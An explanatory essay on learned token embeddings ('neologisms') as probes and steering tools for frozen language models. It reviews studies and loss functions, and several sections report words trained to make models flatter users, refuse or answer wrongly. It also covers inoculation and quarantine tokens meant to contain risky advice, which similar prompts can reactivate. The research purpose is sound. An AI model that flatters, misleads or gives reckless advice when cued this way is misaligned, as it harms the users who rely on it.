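# Learned token embeddings as probes: training new words to test what a language model represents

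## Tokens, embeddings and the purpose of a probe

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can add a new token that appears in no existing text and train only its embedding until the token brings out a chosen behaviour. After such training, the prompt "Give me a [new word] answer" might produce a single sentence where the model would normally write forty.

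A token of this kind is a neologism, a new word for the model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed such words to help people and machines refer to concepts that only one side has, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that a model's idea of a good answer, for example, differs from a human's, so the English word "good" will mislead anyone who uses it for both.

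The method also looks like a way to find out what a model contains. If training a few thousand numbers for a new word is enough to make an otherwise unchanged model flatter its users, the model may already have had a concept of flattery that the new word activates. But the training examples may instead have put the information about flattery into those numbers.

### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed dictionary, the vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a row in the embedding matrix, a large table with one row per token. If "cat" is token 4,217, the model copies out row 4,217. The model never receives the token's letters, so if a researcher labels a new token "wugs", the model cannot infer a plural from the final "s".

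The rows then pass through a stack of layers, in current models usually of the design known as the Transformer. Each layer revises the vector at every position using the vectors at other positions, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. At the end the model takes the last vector, *h*, and compares it with a second table that also has one row, *u*, for each token. The comparison gives every token *v* a score, and the scores become probabilities:

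p(next token is v) = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_w exp(u_w · h)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. To write an answer, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

If a new token has a row only in the first table, the model can read it but not generate it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. Africa and Holmes (2026) added a row to both tables in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* so that the model could also use the word in its answers.

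The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which soon becomes very small, so researchers add the logarithms of those probabilities instead. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. For one of their new words, Hewitt and colleagues wanted answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, would assign high probability. They set the threshold at an average of 0.03 nats per byte (roughly per letter) above a reference answer. For two answers of 500 letters each, that difference adds up to 15 nats, which makes one answer about three million times as probable as the other.

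### Training one row and freezing the rest

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the answers the researcher wants. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each adjustable number moved slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's billions of weights in this way. To train a new word, researchers freeze those weights and apply the step only to the new row *e*:

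e ← e − η · (slope of the loss at e)

Here η is the step size. The frozen layers still strongly influence the result, because the slope at *e* depends on what they do with it. Training moves the row to a place where these layers produce the wanted answers. Since nothing else changes, the model processes a prompt without the new word exactly as it did before. Hewitt and colleagues put some emphasis on this guarantee.

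LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers. It leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds a trained correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a correction of rank 32 has about 262,000 numbers to train, while full training would adjust nearly 17 million. Africa and Holmes use LoRA at this rank on models of 27 to 32 billion weights. Their new word consists of two vectors that fill about 20 kilobytes. Unlike a new word, which affects only the prompts that contain it, a LoRA correction alters the processing of every input while it is switched on.

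A steering vector changes a model's activations partway through its computation. One common way to make one is to run the model on, for example, flattering and plain answers to the same questions, average the activations at some layer for each group, and take the difference. Adding that difference to the activations while the model writes pushes its answers towards flattery, and subtracting it pushes them away. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that when training on bad data had induced traits such as sycophancy, steering against them reversed the change. Steering requires access to the model's internals while it writes, whereas a new word is part of the prompt and needs no change to the computation. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's own summary of the work, treats these categories loosely and describes fine-tuning and steering as "really the same family of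 things".

### Reading out and putting in

In research on language models, a probe usually means a classifier. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. For example, to test whether a model distinguishes nouns from verbs, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through it, stores each word's activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to tell nouns from verbs using only those activations. If the classifier does well on words it was not trained on, the activations must contain the information in some form.

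A probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own abilities as well as on the activations it is given. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who were among the first to use probes, compared them to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. A large classifier may simply "learn the task", as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) puts it. If the activations reveal only which word is which, the classifier can memorise a list of nouns and a list of verbs, and its high score then reflects its own capacity to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still warns that high accuracy may reflect the probe's capacity, and recommends Hewitt and Liang's check, which is to see how well the same probe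 learns random labels.

A probe may correctly detect information that the model never uses. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word. The researchers found the relevant feature along a single direction in the embedding space, but the model might not use it and might instead have memorized which article goes with each familiar word. So they created tokens whose embeddings differ only along that direction, to test whether the model's choice of article changes with it.

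Researchers train an ordinary probe, which is separate from the model, to interpret activations taken from the model. When they use a new word as a probe, they instead put its vector into the model and observe what the model does.

Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, argued for testing a language model by giving it new words. A person who hears "I saw a blick" knows that "blick" is a noun and can use it in other sentences. To see whether BERT, a model that fills in blanks, could do the same, Kim and Smolensky gave it made-up tokens in sentences that showed their grammatical category. *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) reports that they trained only the embeddings of those tokens, starting from random values. BERT could apply the category in new contexts to some degree, but with clear limits. Kim and Smolensky argued that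 the method avoids the doubts about classifiers because it does not train a separate one.

That is only partly true, because even without a classifier to learn the task, the trained vector can learn things. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a trained prompt as its probe and tested it by assigning each distinct word a random part of speech. The probe still reached 74.48% accuracy, less than 20 points below its score on the real parts of speech. The paper questions the random-label test rather than the probe, and it may be right. But given this result, we can't assume that whatever a trained input brings out of a model was there beforehand.

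### Where learned words come from

The practice predates current language models. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, trace it to 1993 work by David Rumelhart and Peter Todd, who added nodes for new concepts to a small trained network, updated only those nodes, and looked at what the network inferred about the concepts.

The modern version began as a cheaper way to adapt one large model to many tasks, without storing a full copy for each. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze T5, a Google model, and placed a handful of trainable vectors in front of the embedded input. These vectors, called a soft prompt, serve as an instruction but need not match any real words. For the largest T5, a soft prompt of five vectors took 20,480 numbers per task, compared with 11 billion for a tuned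 copy. The method performed worse than full tuning on smaller models, but matched it at 11 billion weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. At that size, even a single vector gave strong results, so one embedding of 4,096 numbers can greatly change what a large model does.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, made the trained vector usable more like a word. Their method, textual inversion, uses a frozen image generator and three to five pictures of, for example, a particular teapot. It trains one embedding for a new token, S*, until prompts such as "A photo of S*" lead the generator to reproduce the teapot. The user can then ask for an oil painting of S*, or for S* on the beach. The researchers also had people describe the objects in up to 30 words, but images made from those captions were less accurate and missed details such as the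 colour pattern on the teapot. With the learned words, precise shapes often came out wrong, and the generator could not place two learned objects side by side.

Gal and colleagues also found a trade-off that is relevant to any learned word. Embeddings that stayed close to those of real words fitted easily into new sentences but lost detail, while embeddings that moved far away captured more of the object but made the model worse at following instructions about what to do with it.

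A new word and a soft prompt are mechanically almost the same, since both are trained vectors that enter a frozen model at the input, but people train and use them differently. A soft prompt comes before every input for its task and is not intended to mean anything in a sentence. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, add that prefixes learned for separate tasks do not combine without retraining. A new word appears inside ordinary sentences during training, and the user can then choose where to put it and can qualify or negate it.

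Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on the answers that Gemma, an open Google model, had scored highest. Each training request asked for a response that was "good" in this new sense. They then asked for responses that were "extremely not" good, a phrase absent from the training. Gemma refused one such request, for a tiramisu recipe, and it often gives refusals its lowest scores. On average, it scored the "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2. The gap is modest, but there would be no reason to expect it if the word worked only as an on-off switch.

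### Present, assembled or supplied

A word that works can owe its success to three different states of affairs.

The model may already have the concept, in which case the new row only has to connect to it. Studdiford and Misra provide a nearly clear example. They taught two models that accept both images and text a pair of new nouns, one for a picture of a single imaginary creature and one for a picture of several. The captions were identical apart from the noun, so their wording didn't indicate which noun was plural. After training, the models preferred the correct choice of "is" or "are" at rates above chance, even when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. The training hadn't taught agreement, so that knowledge must have come from the frozen weights.

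At the other extreme, training may supply the content. An embedding can be trained on photographs of one person's teapot, for example. The image generator already represents teapots, colours and patterns in general, but the facts about this teapot come from the photographs, and the embedding stores them.

In an intermediate case, training assembles the concept from parts the model already has. An experiment by Berthon and colleagues with ordinary words shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. They gave several open models a task on short strings of bits, with three worked examples. Adding the name "XOR" substantially raised accuracy on that operation, which outputs 1 when two bits differ. Neither the name nor a description in words helped with the opposite operation, XNOR. The name "XNOR" is about fifteen times rarer in print than "XOR", but the operation is XOR with the answer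 flipped, so a model that can compute XOR and flip the answer has the parts it needs.

Suppose someone trained a new word's embedding until a model got XNOR right. Three explanations would fit the same score. The embedding might trigger an XNOR procedure in the model that the operation's rare English name fails to trigger. It might make the model compute XOR and flip the result. Or, because there are so few possible inputs, it might store something close to a list of the answers.

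## How a new word is trained into a frozen model

### The case for new words

In the position paper by Hewitt and colleagues, the clearest examples of concepts that only machines have come from games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game whose 37th move looked very strange to top players. The program may have recognised a pattern that Go players have no name for. In chess, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays at a superhuman level, and taught them to four leading grandmasters, so people can learn some machine concepts that are foreign to them.

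A useful word also needs the right amount of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never come up, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues think that AI researchers often miss this middle level, because they either trace individual computations or look only at inputs and outputs. They also hope that new names will make researchers more careful. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume that the unit detects what they mean by sentiment, which a made-up name would not do.

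Hewitt and colleagues largely concede the objection that English can already describe any concept, given enough words, but they point out that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. For example, it would be difficult to talk about houseboats without the word "house". The remaining claim is weaker than the paper's title, because new words would make understanding easier but wouldn't be strictly necessary for it.

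Another objection is that larger models will share human concepts anyway. The reply is that the gap between human and machine concepts may narrow while machines approach human ability, but should widen again once they surpass it. This assumes that superhuman skill rests on concepts that someone could name and teach. The AlphaZero work supports that assumption for chess, but it may not hold everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues answer those who would prefer a complete map of a model's circuits by pointing out that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand the worm.

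### Words for length and diversity

The paper's experiments are more modest than its argument. They use a small model, Gemma 2B, and two of their three new words stand for human concepts that already have English names.

Gemma 2B wrote much shorter answers than users asked for. To fix this, Hewitt and colleagues took 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied user requests, and added a sentence to each asking for either 400 to 600 or 600 to 1000 words. One such sentence was "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words", with a new token in place of "ensure". Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a first answer to each question. The researchers then told it how many words to add or cut until the length was right, and trained the new token so that Gemma favoured the corrected answer over the first. On new questions, the original Gemma never met either length requirement. With the new token it often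 did, and its answers were longer when the prompt asked for the longer range.

The range stays in the prompt in ordinary digits, so the new token can't simply mean "long". The token seems to make the model follow numbers it could already process but wasn't following. Both ranges appeared in training, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the token would work for, say, 1,500 words.

The second new word was meant to make answers more diverse. Gemini wrote up to five different answers to the same question, given its earlier answers each time. Hewitt and colleagues trained the new token in prompts that asked for the second, third or later response, using the answer at that position as the preferred response and the previous answer as the rejected one. They then tested it on a game in which the model tries to guess a hidden whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of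 finding the number within ten tries and over 99% within forty. Gemma mostly guesses 5 and 7, so its chance after a hundred tries is only about 20%, close to the 22% limit for a player who names only those two numbers. With the new token, Gemma's guesses spread out and its chance of success rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that this is a toy test, but the effect did carry over from general questions to a number game.

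### The training procedure

Hewitt and colleagues presented a fuller version of the method at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. To make a word for short answers, they first add a token to the vocabulary and a row to the embedding matrix. The row needs starting values, which they copy from an existing word unrelated to the concept. They used "accurate" for the three concepts that concern length and "single" for the other four. Before training, then, the model treats the new token just as it would treat "accurate", and any later difference comes from the training. (The position paper started its tokens from "Ensure", which for the length token was the word it replaced.)

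Next, the researchers write the prompts by taking a question such as "How do I get promoted?" and adding "Give me a [new word] answer." In this directive form, they request the concept without explaining it.

Each prompt then gets a chosen answer, which shows the concept, and a rejected answer, which shows the model's default behaviour. The researchers produced the chosen answers by giving a strong language model the same question with an instruction in English. For short answers the instruction was "Be as concise as possible." For single-sentence answers it was much longer and promised a tip of $5,000. The model learning the word is trained on only the question, the new token and the two answers, without the instruction, so the new embedding row has to capture the instruction's effect on the text.

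Finally, gradient descent updates the new row *e*. If *D* is the set of examples, each with a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y_c* and a rejected answer *y_r*, training looks for the row that solves

min over e of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r) over D

where *L* is the loss.

### The loss

The simplest option for *L* is the likelihood loss, −log p(y_c | x). It falls by one for every nat that the chosen answer's log-probability rises, and it doesn't depend on the rejected answer.

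Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses both answers. Let *g_c* be the number of nats that the chosen answer has gained since training began, and *g_r* the same for the rejected answer:

g_c = log p(y_c | x) − log p₀(y_c | x)

g_r = log p(y_r | x) − log p₀(y_r | x)

Here p₀ is the model with the new row still at its starting values. The DPO loss is

−log σ(β(g_c − g_r))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply it rises. The position paper uses β = 0.2. At the start both gains are zero, so σ is one half and the loss is 0.69. As the chosen answer's gain rises above the other's, the loss falls towards zero and flattens out, so pairs that training has already separated have little further effect on the embedding.

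The weakness of DPO is that only the difference between the gains counts. Suppose the chosen answer loses 20 nats and the rejected one loses 60. The difference is 40 and the loss is practically zero, yet the model has become less likely to write the answer the researcher wanted. Hewitt and colleagues ran into this problem in their early experiments, where both answers became less probable and the model's text fell apart. They switched to a loss called APO-up, which adds a second term:

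L = −log σ(β(g_c − g_r)) − log σ(β g_c)

In the example, the second term would rise from 0.69 to about 4.0, so training can no longer lower the loss by making both answers improbable. *mDPO* (2024), which covers models that take both images and text, describes the same fault in DPO and adds a similar term.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed anchored preference optimization (APO), a family of losses that let researchers specify whether each answer's probability should rise or fall. One version raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Another lowers both, the rejected one further, for cases where the model already writes better answers than the chosen ones.

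Both papers by Hewitt and colleagues print the first term of APO-up with what looks like the wrong sign. In the notation used here, the printed version is

−log σ( β log [p(y_c | x) / p(y_r | x)] + β log [p₀(y_c | x) / p₀(y_r | x)] )

Expanding β(g_c − g_r) gives a minus sign where this formula has a plus. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also define the DPO loss using a difference. According to the position paper, the loss rewards an increase in the ratio relative to its original value, which requires a minus sign.

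The sign would matter in practice. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a 90-word answer is usually far more probable at the start of training than a 787-word one. If its log-probability were 150 nats higher, then with the plus sign and β = 0.2 the first term would start at −log σ(60), which is effectively zero, and would contribute nothing to training a word for short answers. The plus is almost certainly a misprint, although confirming this would require the training code.

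### What the pairs teach

Hewitt and colleagues base the method on the distributional hypothesis, the linguist J. R. Firth's idea that the contexts a word occurs in define its meaning. A trained token's contexts are the pairs of answers, and the token may pick up any difference between the answers in a pair, including differences the researcher did not intend.

An experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues shows how much this can matter, although they trained a whole model rather than a single row. They built two sets of about 29,000 pairs in which the rejected answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and the chosen answers came from the stronger GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo made small improvements to Llama's answers for one set and wrote new answers from scratch for the other. With the same loss, training on the first set raised Llama's best score on a test of difficult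 questions by 7.65 points, while training on the second lowered it by 1.70. The probabilities of the answers moved in much the same way both times. The researchers conclude that the model learns from any difference within a pair, and that many differences between freshly written answers have nothing to do with quality.

For most of the new words, a stronger model also wrote the chosen answers from scratch. The single-sentence word may have come to mean more than its name implies. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, it gives Gemma's answers a terse tone that a plain request for a single sentence does not produce.

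### Results on seven concepts

For the main experiment, Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a newer model with about four billion weights. They sampled three answers to each of 700 LIMA questions, which gave 2,100 training examples per word, and tested each word on 100 other questions. They scored some concepts by counting words or sentences, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate each response from 1 to 10 for flattery, refusals and wrong answers.

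They report the results as the gap closed:

gap closed = (score with the new word − default score) / (score of the training examples − default score)

A word that changes nothing gets 0%, and one that matches its training examples gets 100%.

| Concept | Measure | Default | Training examples | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% |
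| Short text | words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% |
| Single sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
| Flattery | rating | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | rating | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answer | rating | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

Gemma's default answers average 787.1 words, while the training examples for the new word for short text average 90.1, a gap of 697.0 words. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 54.0 words, which closes about 105% of that gap.

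The average over all seven concepts is 92%. Only long text falls well short, though the new word still added about 268 words to the typical answer. A figure above 100% means the answers went further than the word's examples, which is not always an improvement. The score for short text is a word count, so it doesn't distinguish a brief but complete answer from one that leaves out something essential.

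The choice of loss made a large difference for some words. With the likelihood loss, the average fell from 92% to 70%. The word for frequent "like" dropped from 103% to 30%, flattery from 103% to 65%, and long text from 37% to 4%. (The 37% appears as 36% in the table because of rounding.) The two losses did about equally well on short and single-sentence answers, and the likelihood loss did slightly better on wrong answers. One plausible reason for the large drops is that an answer full of "like" is still mostly ordinary English. The likelihood loss rewards predicting all of it, whereas a comparison with the default answer puts more weight on the differences.

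All seven concepts are easy to request in plain English, and a modern chat model can follow most such requests. These results therefore show that a single row can replace an instruction, but not that the method can find a concept that people have no word for.

### A closer match to English descriptions

For the next experiment, Hewitt and colleagues picked five concepts at random from AxBench, a benchmark for methods that steer language models. The concepts included references to islands, forms of the word "write" and references to payments. In one example, someone asks how to get promoted and the answer includes the phrase "surrounded by water with no way to get to the promotion mainland".

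Here Gemma itself generated the training examples. Its prompt included an English description of the concept for the chosen answers but not for the rejected ones. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, which removes one source of accidental differences between them. It also means Gemma could already produce the behaviour when given the description, so the new word only had to replace the description.

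Gemini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for how well it followed the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, a kind of average that is zero if any of them is zero. On four of the five concepts, the new word scored within 0.03 points of the English description. For example, on islands the new word scored 1.89 and the description 1.92, while Gemma scored 0.40 with neither. The exception was payments, where the new word scored 1.54 and the description 1.72. The answers with that new word expressed the concept perfectly but followed the user's instruction less well.

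Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn a new word from examples in its prompt, without training. The prompt contained ten questions per concept, each followed by an accepted and a rejected answer. On five of the seven concepts, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average, against roughly 100% for the trained embeddings. It closed 71% for single-sentence answers but only 13% for "like". The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 96% and 86% with the same kind of prompt. The comparison with training is uneven, because the embeddings were trained on 2,100 examples and the prompts had ten. Still, the low score suggests that Gemma's difficulty was in working out the concept from the prompt, since the same frozen weights could produce the behaviour when given a suitable embedding.

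### Embeddings that grow too long

The norm of an embedding is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training could make the norm of a new word's embedding unusually large, and worried about how such an embedding would behave in general use. Each layer of a Transformer adds its result to the vector it receives. If that vector starts out very long, the additions change it relatively little, and the surrounding words may have less influence on how the model interprets the new word. Gal and colleagues had found a related problem in image generators, where embeddings far from those of real words fitted less well into new sentences.

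As a remedy, Hewitt and colleagues added a hinge penalty to the loss:

0.1 · max(‖e‖ − 1, 0)

The penalty is zero when the norm ‖e‖ is at most 1. Above 1, it grows in proportion to the excess, so it pulls the row back towards a norm of 1 with constant strength.

The paper reports the norm penalty's effect only for words trained on several wordings of the request, for about ten times as many steps. On the original wording, the penalty raised the average share of the gap closed from 94% to 106%. Over a wider set of prompts, including some with "not" and some with two new words, it raised the average from 86% to 89%. But it lowered the average from 76% to 54% on plain requests for two concepts at once. If large norms were the main obstacle to combining new words, the penalty should have helped most on those requests.

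### A comparison with LoRA

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compares training a new word with LoRA on Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights. LoRA trains far more numbers than a new word does, so we might expect it to work better. The two concepts tested were answers of fewer than 50 words and "kidmode", the paper's name for answers that a schoolchild could understand.

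They used all 1,030 training questions and all 300 test questions in LIMA, and had GPT-4o-mini write the answers. As rejected answers, they used near-opposites of each concept instead of Mistral's defaults. These were texts of 400 to 450 words for the first concept and doctoral-level technical explanations for the second. Each new word had 4,096 trainable numbers, and each rank-8 LoRA correction had about 3.4 million. The LoRA models were given the same questions without "Give me a [new word] answer", because the behaviour was supposed to become their default. Both methods used APO-up, which Park and colleagues print with the minus sign.

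| Method | Average words (short) | Gap closed | Rating out of 10 (kidmode) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Training examples | 41.2 | 100% | 7.5 | 100% |
| Instruction in English | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| New word | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 346.3 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 81.7 | 84.5% | 4.1 | 23.4% |

On these figures the new words beat LoRA, but the result for short answers is largely due to a fault in the LoRA model. It sometimes repeated the same sentences until it reached the length limit, which pushed its average above the default. Its median answer had 75.5 words, which corresponds to closing 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited because they did not search for the best LoRA settings.

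In the kidmode comparison, Park and colleagues describe the set-ups as matched, but they list ten passes through the data for the new word and only five for LoRA. This mismatch weakens the comparison and also affects the claim that new words train faster. One pass took 54 minutes for the word and 89 for LoRA, so full training would have taken about nine hours for the word and seven and a half for LoRA.

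Training 4,096 numbers can be enough to change style substantially without much damage to the answers. GPT-4o-mini also rated accuracy and relevance, and the median was 9 out of 10 for every method. But a plain English instruction worked just as well as the new word on short answers and clearly better on kidmode. Mistral could evidently already write for children, and the trained row brought out that ability less fully than the instruction did.

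### Tokens that get their meaning from the whole model

Some researchers use "neologism" for new tokens in models that are not frozen. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wanted to tie harmful behaviour to a "quarantine" token, so that a model later trained on bad examples would misbehave only when the token was present. They argue that a new token "evokes nothing", so the model must learn its meaning beforehand.

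Researchers taught the quarantine token to a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model by training it on about 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behave badly in quarantine mode and behave well otherwise. They mixed in the same amount of ordinary text and updated all the model's weights. After teaching the model to hold conversations, they trained it to give risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the quarantine token in the instructions at the start of each conversation.

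When they removed the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of test cases. A comparison model, which had the same instructions but had never read the documents, did so in 49%. However, prompts that resembled the quarantine instructions could bring the bad behaviour back without the token. The benefit also did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion weights. An ordinary English instruction during the training on bad advice reduced the risky answers further.

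O'Brien and colleagues train their model on documents that explain in English what quarantine mode is, and that training can store the explanation anywhere in the 120 billion weights. If they asked the model what the token means, it could repeat the documents' explanation. Hewitt and colleagues freeze the model, so anything that training adds has to fit into the one new row.

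## What it takes for a word to express a concept

Someone who knows the word "sarcastic" can be sarcastic on request, notice sarcasm in a stranger's letter, and understand "short but not sarcastic". These abilities usually come together in people, but they may not in a language model, because training improves a new token's embedding only for the kinds of prompt in which the token appears. The results so far mostly concern the first ability, making the model produce the concept. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* asks whether a new token behaves like a word in general or more like a binary flag.

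The difference matters if we want to use the word as a probe. If the model can use the word to sort texts it has never seen, the embedding can't have stored the answers, so the model must be computing something from those texts that separates them. And if the word works next to "not" or another new word, the frozen layers must process it somewhat like an ordinary word.

### Six kinds of question

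Developers sometimes have to fine-tune a model on data that contain an unwanted behaviour, such as reckless advice about extreme sports. In inoculation prompting, they put an instruction that asks for the behaviour in front of every bad example. The model then associates the behaviour with the instruction and shows it less when the instruction is absent. But any user can type an English instruction and bring the behaviour back. Africa and Holmes instead use a new word that stands for the behaviour. They train the word on the frozen model before fine-tuning and remove it before release.

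They train each word on about a thousand matched pairs. A pair consists of two answers to the same request, one with the unwanted trait and one without it, so the main difference between them should be the trait. They turn the pairs into six kinds of prompt:

| Form | What the prompt asks | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Name the behaviour in this answer | The new word, or a plain word if the trait is absent |
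| Recognition | Does this answer contain [new word]? | Yes or no |
| Comparison | Which of two answers contains more [new word]? | A or B |
| Counterfactual | Which change would remove [new word] from this answer? | One of three options |
| Description | Describe the behaviour in one sentence | A sentence with the new word in it |
| Directive | A request, then "Give me a [new word] answer" | The answer with the trait |

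Only the directive form is an instruction to behave in the unwanted way, and Hewitt and colleagues used only this form in their main experiment. Here it makes up about a seventh of the training, because recognition counts double.

### Producing without recognising

Africa and Holmes chose this mixture after a pilot of 96 runs on three concepts and two smaller Qwen models (4 and 9 billion weights). A word had to pass two tests on pairs held out from training.

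The recognition test was scored by AUC, the probability that the model favours "yes" more strongly for a random answer with the trait than for a random answer without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the pass mark was 0.80. For the comparison test, the researchers showed the model each pair in both orders and measured how often it picked the same answer. The pass mark was 0.60, which is lenient because random choices would match half the time.

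Words trained on questions passed both tests for all three concepts on both models, although one of 18 repeat runs fell just short on consistency, at 0.55. Words trained only in the directive form failed in 11 of the 12 combinations of two concepts, two models and three versions of the loss. The third concept, risky financial advice, did not fit the directive form. The choice of loss doesn't seem to explain the failures, because APO-up did better than the likelihood loss on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

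The pilot scored the words only as names for their concepts, so it doesn't show how well the failed words changed the model's answers. But Hewitt and colleagues trained words in the same form on a model of similar size, and those words closed 92% of the gap on average. From these two results, it seems that a word can make a model behave in some way without giving the model a usable name for that behaviour.

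The comparison favours the words trained on questions, since their training included the kinds of question used in the test. Even so, if directive training had connected the new embedding to the model's existing concept of, say, sycophancy, we would expect the new word to work in questions too, as the English word does. Grammar might be part of the problem. "Give me a [new word] answer" uses the word as an adjective, while "Does this answer contain [new word]?" uses it as a noun, and an embedding trained for one role may not work in the other.

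### Recognising without producing

For the main experiments, Africa and Holmes trained words on three larger models: Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. All the words scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on recognition and comparison, except those for harassment. Each harassment pair contains a toxic reply and a civil version that another AI model wrote, so the two also differ in register. Africa and Holmes suspect that the harassment words never separated toxicity from the difference in register.

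Naming was harder because the model has to write the new word itself. The words for reckless sports and financial advice scored at least 0.69 on Qwen and OLMo but only 0.44 to 0.65 on Gemma.

A word with a high recognition score is much like the classifier probes of the first section. Training changes only the new embedding row, and the frozen layers use it to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The score is good evidence that the model computes something that distinguishes them. As with a classifier, it doesn't show that the model uses this information when it generates text.

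The same training had little effect on what the frozen models were likely to write. Africa and Holmes put each word alone in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and measured how much it raised the log-probability of the reckless answer relative to the safe one, over 200 requests per task. This margin rose by 0.6 to 1.6 nats on Qwen and did not rise on Gemma. An English label such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" raised it by 4 to 14 nats.

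The new word therefore multiplied the odds of the reckless answer over the safe one by about 1.8 to 5 on Qwen, while the English label multiplied them by 55 to 1.2 million. Suppose the safe answer starts out 10 nats ahead, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the reckless one. The new word's largest effect would still leave the safe answer about 4,400 times as probable, but the label's largest effect would make the reckless answer 55 times as probable as the safe one.

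OLMo is an exception. The new word raised the margin there, but so did every other one-word system prompt, including "thing". The increase is therefore weak evidence of what the word had come to mean.

The English label showed the opposite pattern, working well as an instruction but poorly as a name. When Africa and Holmes put it, in quotation marks, where the new word would go in their questions, the frozen models averaged only 0.40 to 0.77 over the question forms, whereas the trained words for the same two tasks averaged 0.75 to 1.00. Again, grammar may explain some of this, since it is odd to ask whether a text "contains" a full sentence of instructions.

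The production test may have put the new word at a disadvantage, because in training the word appeared inside questions and requests, never alone as a system prompt. The English label is a complete instruction of the kind that system prompts normally contain. A fairer test would measure the same margin with "Give me a [new word] answer", a prompt that at least appeared in the word's training.

I think this reply has some force, but another result in the paper counts against it.

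Africa and Holmes trained a small LoRA correction on the same pairs and questions, using the English label in place of the new word. After training, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 71 to 75% of a set of open questions when its system prompt contained only the label, up from at most 5%. Training that consists mostly of questions can carry over to a system prompt containing only the label. This is a loose comparison with the new word, because the correction had over a hundred times as many trainable parameters and the label already worked as an instruction.

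### The same split in other systems

Success at one of the two abilities also did not guarantee success at the other in a model that both reads and draws pictures. *YoChameleon* (2025) trained a set of 16 tokens to stand for each person, using a few photographs of them. It measured whether the model could tell if the person was in a new photograph, and how closely the pictures it drew of them resembled real photographs.

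| Training data | Recognition accuracy | Similarity of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 0.784 | 0.120 |
| Image generation only | 0.108 | 0.742 |
| Both, with shared tokens | 0.564 | 0.687 |
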